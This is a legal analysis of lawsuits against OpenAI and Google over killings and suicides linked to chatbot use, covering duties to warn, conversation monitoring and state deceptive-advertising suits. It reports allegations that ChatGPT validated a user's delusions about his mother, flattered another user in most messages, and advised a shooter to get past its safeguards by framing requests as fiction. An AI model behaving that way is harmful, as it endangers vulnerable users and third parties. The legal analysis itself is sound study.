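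Yao's proposed duty to keep logs would make more difference. Developers would have to keep tamper-evident records of requests, actions and approvals, and a court could hold missing records against the developer. In *Bouck*, such records could have shown which of the 86 variations contained false claims that Meta's software had added. They could also have helped Meta if they showed that the scammers had written every false claim.

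## Suits against OpenAI over killings by ChatGPT users

Victims of violence do not face the obstacles that ended *Bouck*, because they have physical injuries and bought no shares. But tort law seldom requires a company to protect strangers from its customers, and OpenAI is relying on that rule in suits over shootings at a Florida university and a Canadian school. No ruling on the point had been reported in either group of cases by early December 2026.

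### The Florida State University suits

Vandana Joshi's suit over her husband's death depends on allegations that Phoenix Ikner showed ChatGPT photographs of guns and asked it about crowds and about loading a shotgun. Each question could be innocent on its own, since a hunter might ask about the shotgun and a student might want to avoid crowds at lunch. Joshi argues that a careful company would have noticed what the questions meant together.

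Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack, has also sued, as DeBois (2026) reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*. Her federal suit names OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, Law360 reported. These arguments are much stronger against some of her claims than against others.

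Negligent entrustment is the claim most vulnerable to them, because it depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known about Ikner himself. The leading Florida case is *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). A man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle at a K-Mart shop and shot his former girlfriend, and the state's supreme court held that she could sue the shop for selling it to him. The shop's staff dealt with the buyer in person, whereas Joshi has to find a comparable sign in the conversations, from before the attack was under way. She also has to show that a company can "entrust" access to ChatGPT. The rule developed for physical things such as cars and guns, so this raises much the same difficulty as deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

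Joshi's negligent design claim doesn't require OpenAI to have known about this plan. Under *McCain*, the Florida decision that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, a company owes a duty if its activity creates a foreseeable general risk to others. OpenAI's answer that it could not have known is also less persuasive here, because Joshi alleges that OpenAI failed to build a system that would have alerted it. Strict liability for a defective design doesn't require knowledge, though Joshi would have to persuade the judge that ChatGPT is a product.

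The phrase "failure to warn" is somewhat confusing in these cases. In product liability it normally means failing to tell users about a product's dangers, but an on-screen notice is unlikely to have stopped a man who wanted to kill people. In its argument about a duty to warn, OpenAI seems to be responding to a different complaint, that it should have alerted the police or the university. Joshi's remaining claim, for battery, is against Ikner alone.

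Causation will be difficult to prove on any of the claims against OpenAI, because the shooter could have learned how to load the gun from its manual and when the union was crowded from anyone on campus. Joshi's best answer is that her proposed safeguards would have done more than withhold information, since a human reviewer who saw the photographs and the question about crowds might have called the police. But if the revealing questions came only minutes before the shooting, even a prompt reviewer would have been too late, so the timing of the messages may matter as much as their content.

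In October Joshi responded to OpenAI's free-speech defence by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The state has also brought a civil suit over how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT.

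### The duty to control other people

Under American tort law, someone who overhears a stranger in a bar planning a murder has no duty to call the police. Section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts states this general rule, which New York's highest court applied to gun makers in *Hamilton*. Section 315 also makes an exception for special relationships, such as those between parents and young children or prisons and their inmates.

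The rule covers only failures to act. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. It did not ask whether the station had a special relationship with the teenagers, because the station had created the risk by running the contest. Plaintiffs who say that ChatGPT encouraged or instructed a killer want judges to treat their cases like *Weirum*, while OpenAI wants them treated as failures to intervene.

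The best-known exception to the general rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

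The California Supreme Court held that her parents could sue Poddar's therapists, even though the therapists had alerted the police. A therapist who decides that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or who should have decided so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

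The same court held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty to warn. They knew about the threat and had briefly held Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff. OpenAI can rely on this holding, which suggests that knowing about a danger and having some power to act do not create a duty without the right kind of relationship.

California has since narrowed the exception. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The state's supreme court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened anyone in particular. Under a later statute, a therapist can be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is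 protected. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because it doubted that psychiatrists can predict violence. If a Florida psychiatrist has no such duty under judge-made law, it is hard to see why a chatbot company would, so Joshi probably has a stronger argument that OpenAI created the risk.

### Adams and Soelberg: a delusion about the victim

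In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC, the law firm that filed the suit, calls it the first to accuse OpenAI of causing a homicide and says that ChatGPT "validated and amplified" Soelberg's "paranoid delusions". According to the complaint, ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that his mother's printer was a surveillance device and that she had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car.

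These facts favor the plaintiff more than Joshi's do. ChatGPT allegedly gave Ikner practical information for a crime he had already chosen, and he could have found that information elsewhere. Over months of conversation, it allegedly gave Soelberg a reason to fear his mother, which he could not have looked up. The estate can therefore argue, as in *Weirum*, that the company's own product made Soelberg more dangerous, and it does not need to show that OpenAI failed to control him.

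The features the estate criticises, such as ChatGPT's tendency to agree with the user, also affect many conversations. The estate can therefore challenge them without asking a judge to decide what ChatGPT should have written in one particular reply. The need for such a decision weakened the design claims in the cases about information.

A *Tarasoff* claim would be weaker than it first appears, because the chats that Soelberg had posted online did not show him planning to kill Adams. She was identifiable, and the conversations were about her. But a patient who tells a therapist that he is afraid of his mother is revealing an illness, not necessarily making a threat.

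OpenAI can also argue that Soelberg was already ill and might have reached the same belief alone. The estate would have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the killing, probably with expert evidence on how his beliefs changed. His decision to kill would not automatically break the causal link, because a defendant is usually still liable for harm from someone else's crime if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

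Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI separately. He was OpenAI's customer, so the company more clearly owed him some care. But he was also the killer, so OpenAI can argue that his estate should not profit from the consequences of his crime. A federal ruling in April 2026 dealt only with the parallel proceedings and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

### Tumbler Ridge: an account that OpenAI had closed

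On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September, and the province on 21 September. The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

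OpenAI does not dispute that it closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, or that it considered telling the police and decided not to (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). In a letter to the town, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the attack.

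The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about what its staff concluded in June. One of the April complaints, brought on behalf of a catastrophically injured twelve-year-old girl, alleges that automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators then read the conversations, decided that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). British Columbia also alleges that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

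The September complaints also blame Chris Lehane, who runs the department responsible for public relations. They do so "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs do not yet have proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any role. In the remarks that Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who decided and why, but does not deny that investigators had recommended a report.

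If the investigators did recommend one, their recommendation would be far better evidence of knowledge than anything in *Bouck*. Judge Seeborg had to infer what Meta knew from software and absurd advertisements, whereas OpenAI's employees allegedly read the conversations and wrote down a conclusion. That would be strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee violence by this user.

A belief in June that a user was dangerous would not prove aiding and abetting, because California requires knowledge of the particular wrong that the defendant helped with, in this case an attack the following February. OpenAI's staff knew about the user's first account, but they hindered her by closing it. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew the second account was hers when ChatGPT gave any help through it. The plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI had recognised her when she returned, or that ChatGPT gave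 substantial help before the ban while staff already knew what she intended.

The parties also dispute what ChatGPT wrote to her. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her to get past its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction, and that it called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute". OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

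Those numbers are good evidence that the model had working safeguards and that nobody had set it up to assist killers. But each of the 1,800 refusals also gave OpenAI a chance to notice Van Rootselaar, and a jury might reasonably ask why her second account stayed open. OpenAI's figure for her later use of ChatGPT is more useful to its defence. After a run of cautious replies in autumn 2025, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another AI tool, and OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. If she did her later planning elsewhere, ChatGPT may have contributed little to the attack itself.

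The negligence claim depends less on ChatGPT's replies, since the plaintiffs mainly argue that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. They must prove what the RCMP would have done with a California company's report of violent conversations. Officers might have taken guns out of the house, or spoken to the shooter and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. The attack came eight months after the ban, so they would have had time to act, which may not have been true in Florida.

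### Whether monitoring creates a special relationship

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, denying that it has the duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". It filed the motion some weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

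The comparison with a therapist has weaknesses. A therapist accepts a patient, examines him and is trained to judge whether he is dangerous, whereas OpenAI accepts almost anyone and its staff read only a tiny share of conversations. A therapist can sometimes have a patient committed to hospital, but OpenAI can only close an account, which the user can replace in minutes.

In some respects, though, a chatbot company is better placed than Poddar's psychologist to predict violence. It has an exact record of everything the user typed. People also tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and developers design chatbots to keep users talking. The plaintiffs say OpenAI employed trained threat assessors who judged Van Rootselaar dangerous. The usual objection to *Tarasoff*, that nobody can predict violence, is less convincing from a company whose own experts allegedly predicted it.

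California courts have looked closely at control in more recent cases. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whom a coach had sexually abused sued two sports bodies. USA Taekwondo had a duty to protect the athletes because it registered coaches and could bar them from competitions. The US Olympic Committee had no such duty, although it could put pressure on USA Taekwondo. By analogy, a developer that can suspend users has real control over what they do with the model, but none over what they do with a gun. This distinction favours a claim that OpenAI let a user it knew to be dangerous keep using ChatGPT over a claim that it should have reported that user to the police.

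The few decisions about online services mostly favour defendants. In 2017 Steve Stephens announced on Facebook that he meant to commit murder, and minutes later he shot Robert Godwin, a stranger, in Cleveland. Godwin's family argued that Facebook knew from its constant analysis of users' data that Stephens was dangerous. An Ohio appeals court held in *Godwin v. Facebook* (2020) that Facebook had no special relationship with Stephens and no duty to warn. In *Dyroff*, the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 and also found that the website owed the dead man no duty, because its features were neutral and had not created the risk.

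*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) is more favorable to the plaintiffs. Two men used a modeling website to find women, whom they drugged and raped. A victim alleged that the site's owner knew about the men but did not warn its users. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, since a warning would not have required the owner to edit or remove anyone's posts. It expressed no view on whether the owner owed her a duty. The owner had allegedly heard about these specific men from an outside source, so its knowledge was closer to OpenAI's in June 2025 than to Facebook's. However, the victim used the site, whereas the children in Tumbler Ridge had no connection with OpenAI.

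Plaintiffs can also make a claim that does not depend on a special relationship. A company that undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, if people relied on it or if its efforts made them less safe. OpenAI said in a blog post after the April suits that it notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That post came too late for anyone to have relied on it in June 2025, but it could matter in later cases, particularly if a school or a parent can show that they took fewer precautions because of it.

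A court that extended *Tarasoff* to chatbots would still have to decide who counts as an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar had named her school, a judge might treat the people inside it as a group small enough to be identifiable. If she had only described shooting people somewhere, OpenAI would probably win under *Thompson*. The chat logs should show which she did. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep them sealed in bulk, though the parties are still negotiating over the complete set.

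California law may not apply. In September OpenAI argued that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI has a point, since most of the witnesses are there, but the province itself would rather sue in California.

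Canadian law also starts from the position that people need not protect others from third parties. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a teenager whom a drunken guest injured on the road. The court distinguished these hosts from businesses that serve alcohol, which profit from the drinking, can monitor it, and owe a duty to other road users. A company that sells subscriptions and monitors conversations looks more like the bar than the party host. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the same court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a confidential threat against sex workers in one district of Vancouver. It did not hold that he would have been liable for staying silent, but the case shows that Canadian judges do not always require a named victim.

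### Monitoring and exposure to liability

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong case on knowledge because OpenAI scanned users' conversations. Without the scanning, there would have been no flag, no investigators and no recommendation for anyone to overrule. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that it is legally safer not to scan conversations.

A suit against Google shows why that would be poor advice. Jonathan Gavalas of Florida killed himself in October 2025. His father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, had drawn him into a delusion and sent him, armed with knives, to an area near Miami airport to stop a truck that never came. The complaint alleges that Google had flagged his account 38 times and that no human intervened.

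The number of flags alone does not show what Google knew. A flag may mean only that a message contained a sensitive word, and if no employee saw the flags, proving knowledge is as difficult as it was in *Bouck*. For a claim of aiding and abetting, a single conversation that an OpenAI investigator read is stronger evidence than 38 flags that nobody opened. For negligence, the unopened flags may be the stronger evidence, because a jury could think it careless to build a flagging system and assign nobody to review the 38 flags it produced.

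Avoiding alarms altogether is also risky. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Although the owner pointed out that most tugs did not carry radios, Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Peoni* opinion, held the tugs unseaworthy because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Large chatbot developers already scan conversations, so one that did not would have a weaker defense than the tug owner had.

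| What the developer does | Aiding and abetting | Negligence, if the developer owes a duty |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | Hard to prove, because nobody knows of the crime | The plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have monitored |
| Software flags conversations that no employee reads | Disputed, though Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck* would help the plaintiff | The flags suggest that the developer could have found the danger cheaply |
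| An employee reads the conversation and closes the account | Knowledge is easier to prove, but closing the account ends the help given through it | A jury decides whether closing the account was enough |
| An employee also tells the police | Very hard to prove | The developer has probably acted reasonably, unless it waited too long |

The dilemma is therefore worst for a company that monitors users and then does little. The strength of the incentive not to monitor depends on why a court imposes a duty. If the duty arises because the developer monitors, as an extended version of *Tarasoff* might hold, a developer could escape it by not monitoring. If it arises because the developer released a system that creates a foreseeable risk, as under *McCain*, a developer gains nothing by not monitoring, so the second basis seems better. It would also cover a developer that releases downloadable weights,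 although that developer cannot monitor users and could be careless only in what it did before release.

Congress faced a similar problem in 1995, when a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy was responsible for its users' posts because it had tried to moderate them. Congress responded with Section 230, partly so that services would not be penalized for moderating. Federal law on child sexual abuse material instead requires online services to report the material when they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. A similar rule for threats of violence would have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar only if her conversations met the rule's threshold, and it would have left other companies free not to look for threats.

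*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey of the research institute RAND, anticipated much of this argument before any of these killings. It concludes that developers face significant exposure to liability when third parties misuse their models, and that the treatment of such misuse may vary greatly between states. It also warns that a developer increases its exposure by neglecting the industry's leading safety practices. The report is mostly about large-scale disasters, whereas each suit so far involves a single killer, and in such cases reading the user's conversations matters more than testing the model before release. But its advice fits the table above, in which the developer that takes the most precautions is in the best position.

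### The privacy objection

A duty to report dangerous users would give companies a reason to read more private conversations and send more of them to the police. In *Tort Law vs. Privacy* (2014), the law professor Eugene Volokh observed that negligence law can push businesses to collect and disclose information about people to avoid being sued. People use chatbots to discuss their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and most of those who describe violence are writing fiction or venting.

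Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, one in a million of whom is planning an attack, and a filter that correctly classifies 99 per cent of users. The filter would catch 990 of the 1,000 attackers but also flag about ten million innocent people. Human reviewers could discard most of those cases, but a company that pays damages only for the attackers it misses will tend to report too many people. An unexpected visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis.

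Justice Clark made a related objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent. He thought patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and that less treatment would lead to more violence. The majority replied that confidentiality must give way when other people are in danger. Clark's concern applies to chatbots too, because a user who expects to be reported can move to another company's model, or to an unmonitored open-weight model on his own computer. Van Rootselaar allegedly said she would switch merely because ChatGPT's answers had become more cautious.

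The objection is much weaker once a company has scanned the conversation and an employee has read it. By then the user has lost most of her privacy, and the company only has to decide whether to tell the police. A duty limited to serious threats that a trained reviewer has confirmed would add little surveillance to what OpenAI already does. It would not cover Ikner's questions unless somebody had read them in time.

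OpenAI's own privacy arguments have fared poorly in court. It asked Corley to keep the chat logs secret, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing their customers' messages. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, The Canadian Press reported. The province had wanted the logs, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand them over, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

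Even where the Stored Communications Act applies, it lets a company voluntarily give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The Act would not have stopped OpenAI from reporting an imminent attack. It gives less protection to a company that reports a user who seems dangerous but has no date in mind, which may have been how Van Rootselaar appeared in June 2025.

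## State suits over OpenAI's safety claims

The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings have to prove that OpenAI owed them a duty and contributed to a killing. A state that sues OpenAI for deceptive advertising may not have to prove either. Florida brought such a suit in June 2026, followed by eight more states on 14 October and Texas nine days later. California's attorney general sued in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Most of the claims are direct, accusing OpenAI itself of misleading or harming the public.

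### What a state has to prove

Florida's consumer-protection statute (FDUTPA) forbids any "representation, omission, or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably", to the consumer's detriment. The test concerns a typical consumer, so the state does not have to find a particular person who believed the advertisement. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, whereas a claim of aiding and abetting would usually require actual knowledge.

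The Texas attorney general reads the state's statute even more broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026) report in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that he maintains the state can sue over a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm. A judge might reject that reading.

Legal claims based on advertising also avoid several problems that have arisen in the chatbot cases. FDUTPA applies to "any good or service", so a judge does not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI wrote its own advertisements, so Section 230 should not protect them, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

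But these laws may do little for people whom users injure. FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury or death, so Vandana Joshi could not use it to recover for her husband's killing even if she proved that OpenAI's advertising was false. Connecticut's statute, though, let the Sandy Hook families sue over deaths.

### The statements and the facts alleged against them

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot from OpenAI's website saying that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which reads "Not so." in full, denies that claim.

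The eight October suits came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that each state filed in its own courts, but that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Texas's petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), also repeats Florida's charge that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". The number of suits is weak evidence that the accusations are true, since the states did not all reach them independently.

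| Subject | What OpenAI said or did | What the states allege |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | Called safety "core to our mission" | OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model one week of safety evaluation instead of months, and Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time |
| Children | Advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version does not check ages, and parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts |
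| Age ratings | Classified the app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and over | Users can easily get around some safeguards, and OpenAI does too little to find out who is a child |
| Reliability | Promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Chatbots misreport the news in about 45 per cent of answers, and courts have fined lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT invented |

The claims about children are the strongest. OpenAI can call "core to our mission" puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. But a court can test "safe by default," which describes how the product behaves before anyone changes a setting, and parents rely on age ratings to decide what a child may download.

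Florida's evidence on this point is somewhat old, however. Its main example is Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his death. It also cites an August 2025 study in which researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use and self-injury from ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Florida can use the earlier events to show that older assurances were false, but it will need evidence of how ChatGPT treats teenagers now to show that the current slogan is false.

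The reliability claims are weaker. The 45 per cent figure comes from a study of four AI assistants' answers to news questions and includes poor sourcing as well as factual mistakes. Florida also objects to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. These may suggest that ChatGPT is dependable, but they do not promise that it never makes mistakes. Florida's better argument is that the advertisements should have mentioned its mistakes.

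### Remedies, replies and rulings

Florida's complaint has ten counts. Four are under FDUTPA, and the others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, which means harming the health or safety of the community at large. The fraud count is much harder to prove than the FDUTPA counts, because Florida must show that OpenAI knew its claim about teenagers was false and that people relied on it. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known", but showing only that OpenAI should have known would not be enough for fraud.

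Florida wants damages, civil penalties and a permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users there, and if a judge counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum could reach $10 billion. For comparison, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

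Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on only two counts, deceptive trade practices and breaking a state law on children's online safety. The state is seeking a ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with backing from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). This is a reason to read the petition sceptically, but it doesn't affect whether the advertisements were false.

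On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, to keep minors off it, and to stop developing new models without independent safeguards. A deception claim fits an order about advertising but not one about new models, because no one has been misled by a model that does not exist yet. For an order about new models, Florida would have to rely on a claim such as nuisance.

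Florida courts have been wary of nuisance suits like this. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County wanted a judge to make gun manufacturers redesign their guns, and a state appeals court refused, calling the suit an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. The trial judge had also reasoned that the manufacturers did not control the guns causing the harm. Florida can answer the point about control because OpenAI still runs ChatGPT. The state will find it harder to explain why a judge, rather than the legislature, should decide when OpenAI may build a new model.

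OpenAI's public replies have mostly been about children. In a June statement about an investigation by several states, quoted by Fortune (2026), it said that "Today's ChatGPT includes a more protective experience for minors". After the October suits, it said it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Those protections are relevant to whether a court should order changes now, but they are a poor answer to a demand for penalties over what OpenAI said in 2024 and 2025.

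The only reported ruling is about which court should hear Florida's case. Florida claims that OpenAI violated a federal children's online privacy law and that the violation was also an unfair practice under state law. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because of that reference to federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court sent it back in September, holding that it had no jurisdiction over the state's claims. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the request for an injunction as still under deliberation. No reported ruling has yet addressed whether any of OpenAI's statements was deceptive.

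### Promoting safety, heavy use or crime

A company can promote a chatbot by promising that it is safe, by encouraging people to depend on it, or by advertising it for something illegal. Different legal theories apply to each.

All the suits allege that OpenAI made false promises of safety, which is a deceptive practice. Such a promise seldom explains why one person attacked another, since someone planning a shooting does not choose ChatGPT because OpenAI says it is safe for teenagers. The promise matters more if it persuaded somebody else to take fewer precautions, such as a parent who stopped checking a child's conversations. It can also support a victim's claim that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

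Encouraging dependence fits better under the ban on unfair practices. In Florida a practice can be unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm, they could not reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A victim could also argue that features that encourage dependence are a design defect. Florida alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had made a historic mathematical discovery, then told him he needed a paid subscription to develop it. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT flattered Brooks in 91 per cent of its messages. The eight states also accuse OpenAI of encouraging dependence, and Texas calls ChatGPT addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

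Some of the evidence on dependence is thin. Florida cites a newspaper's finding that ChatGPT says "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but the newspaper analysed conversations that users chose to share publicly, and "yes" is the right answer to many questions. OpenAI's 2025 admission that an update to GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" is more damaging. If dependence made a user delusional and violent, as Suzanne Adams's estate alleges, this evidence would help his victim's claim.

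Florida also argues that ChatGPT deceives people by calling itself "I". This claim is weak because few adults who open an app called ChatGPT think a person is typing the answers, though a young child might. Florida is also asking a judge to regulate the chatbot's own words, so OpenAI could again raise the First Amendment.

If a company advertised a chatbot for use in crime, a victim could rely on inducement, the theory that survived in *Cox*, or on the unfair-trade theory from *Soto*. Florida comes close to alleging this when it writes that ChatGPT has "aided and abetted" mass shooters. But none of its ten counts is for aiding and abetting, and the advertisements it describes are about farming, recipes and car repairs. It also quotes ChatGPT recommending a rifle to a journalist posing as a would-be school shooter, though that was an answer to one user, not an advertisement. Published accounts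 of the other states' suits do not mention any advertising for crime either.

### When a warning protects the company

OpenAI's best precedent on warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case from Georgia. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT accurately summarised parts of the complaint that he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it responded with a message that it could not open the link, but later generated a fictitious complaint accusing a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon established that this was false and did not publish it.

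Judge Tracie Cason gave OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. She also found no evidence of negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had told users about the rest, and Walters had not shown what a more careful developer would have done. Walters also lost because he had suffered no harm and could not show that OpenAI had defamed him knowingly or recklessly.

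The warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters* because Riehl saw them while he was using ChatGPT, and one of them concerned the document he had asked about. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's advertisements, including one about a farm, do not disclose that it can be wrong. OpenAI can reply that anyone who then opens ChatGPT will see a notice that it makes mistakes. That is a reasonable defence to the claims about reliability but a poor one to the claims about safety, because a parent who reads the notice will think of wrong dates and bad arithmetic, not of a chatbot helping a child to plan a suicide.

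A warning is also less effective when it contradicts the advertising. Under FDUTPA, Florida's courts must give great weight to federal decisions on deceptive advertising, in which courts consider the overall impression an advertisement creates. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had sent small businesses and individuals cheques, usually for $3.50, with small print on the back saying that anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for internet access. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was true. Similarly, under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, a disclosure can qualify a claim but not contradict it. By that standard, OpenAI could advertise ChatGPT for bookkeeping and add that users should check the figures, but it could not advertise ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and rely on a sentence in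 its terms of service saying that the answers may be harmful.

Some case law favors OpenAI. In *Zlotnick v. Premier Sales Group* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected a flat buyer's FDUTPA claim because the reservation agreement he had signed made clear that the deal was not binding. But a person reserving an expensive flat can be expected to read a short agreement. People can use ChatGPT without an account, and Florida alleges that they can start typing before OpenAI has shown them any terms.

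OpenAI also warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". Florida cites this as proof that OpenAI knew about the danger. OpenAI could reply that the warning proves it hid nothing, but few parents read technical reports, and the advertisements they saw were more reassuring.

Cason's finding on negligence may also be hard to repeat. Walters had no evidence of what OpenAI should have done differently, whereas Florida alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week to release GPT-4o a day before a rival Google model. If Florida proves that, OpenAI's general efforts to make ChatGPT safer will be less persuasive.

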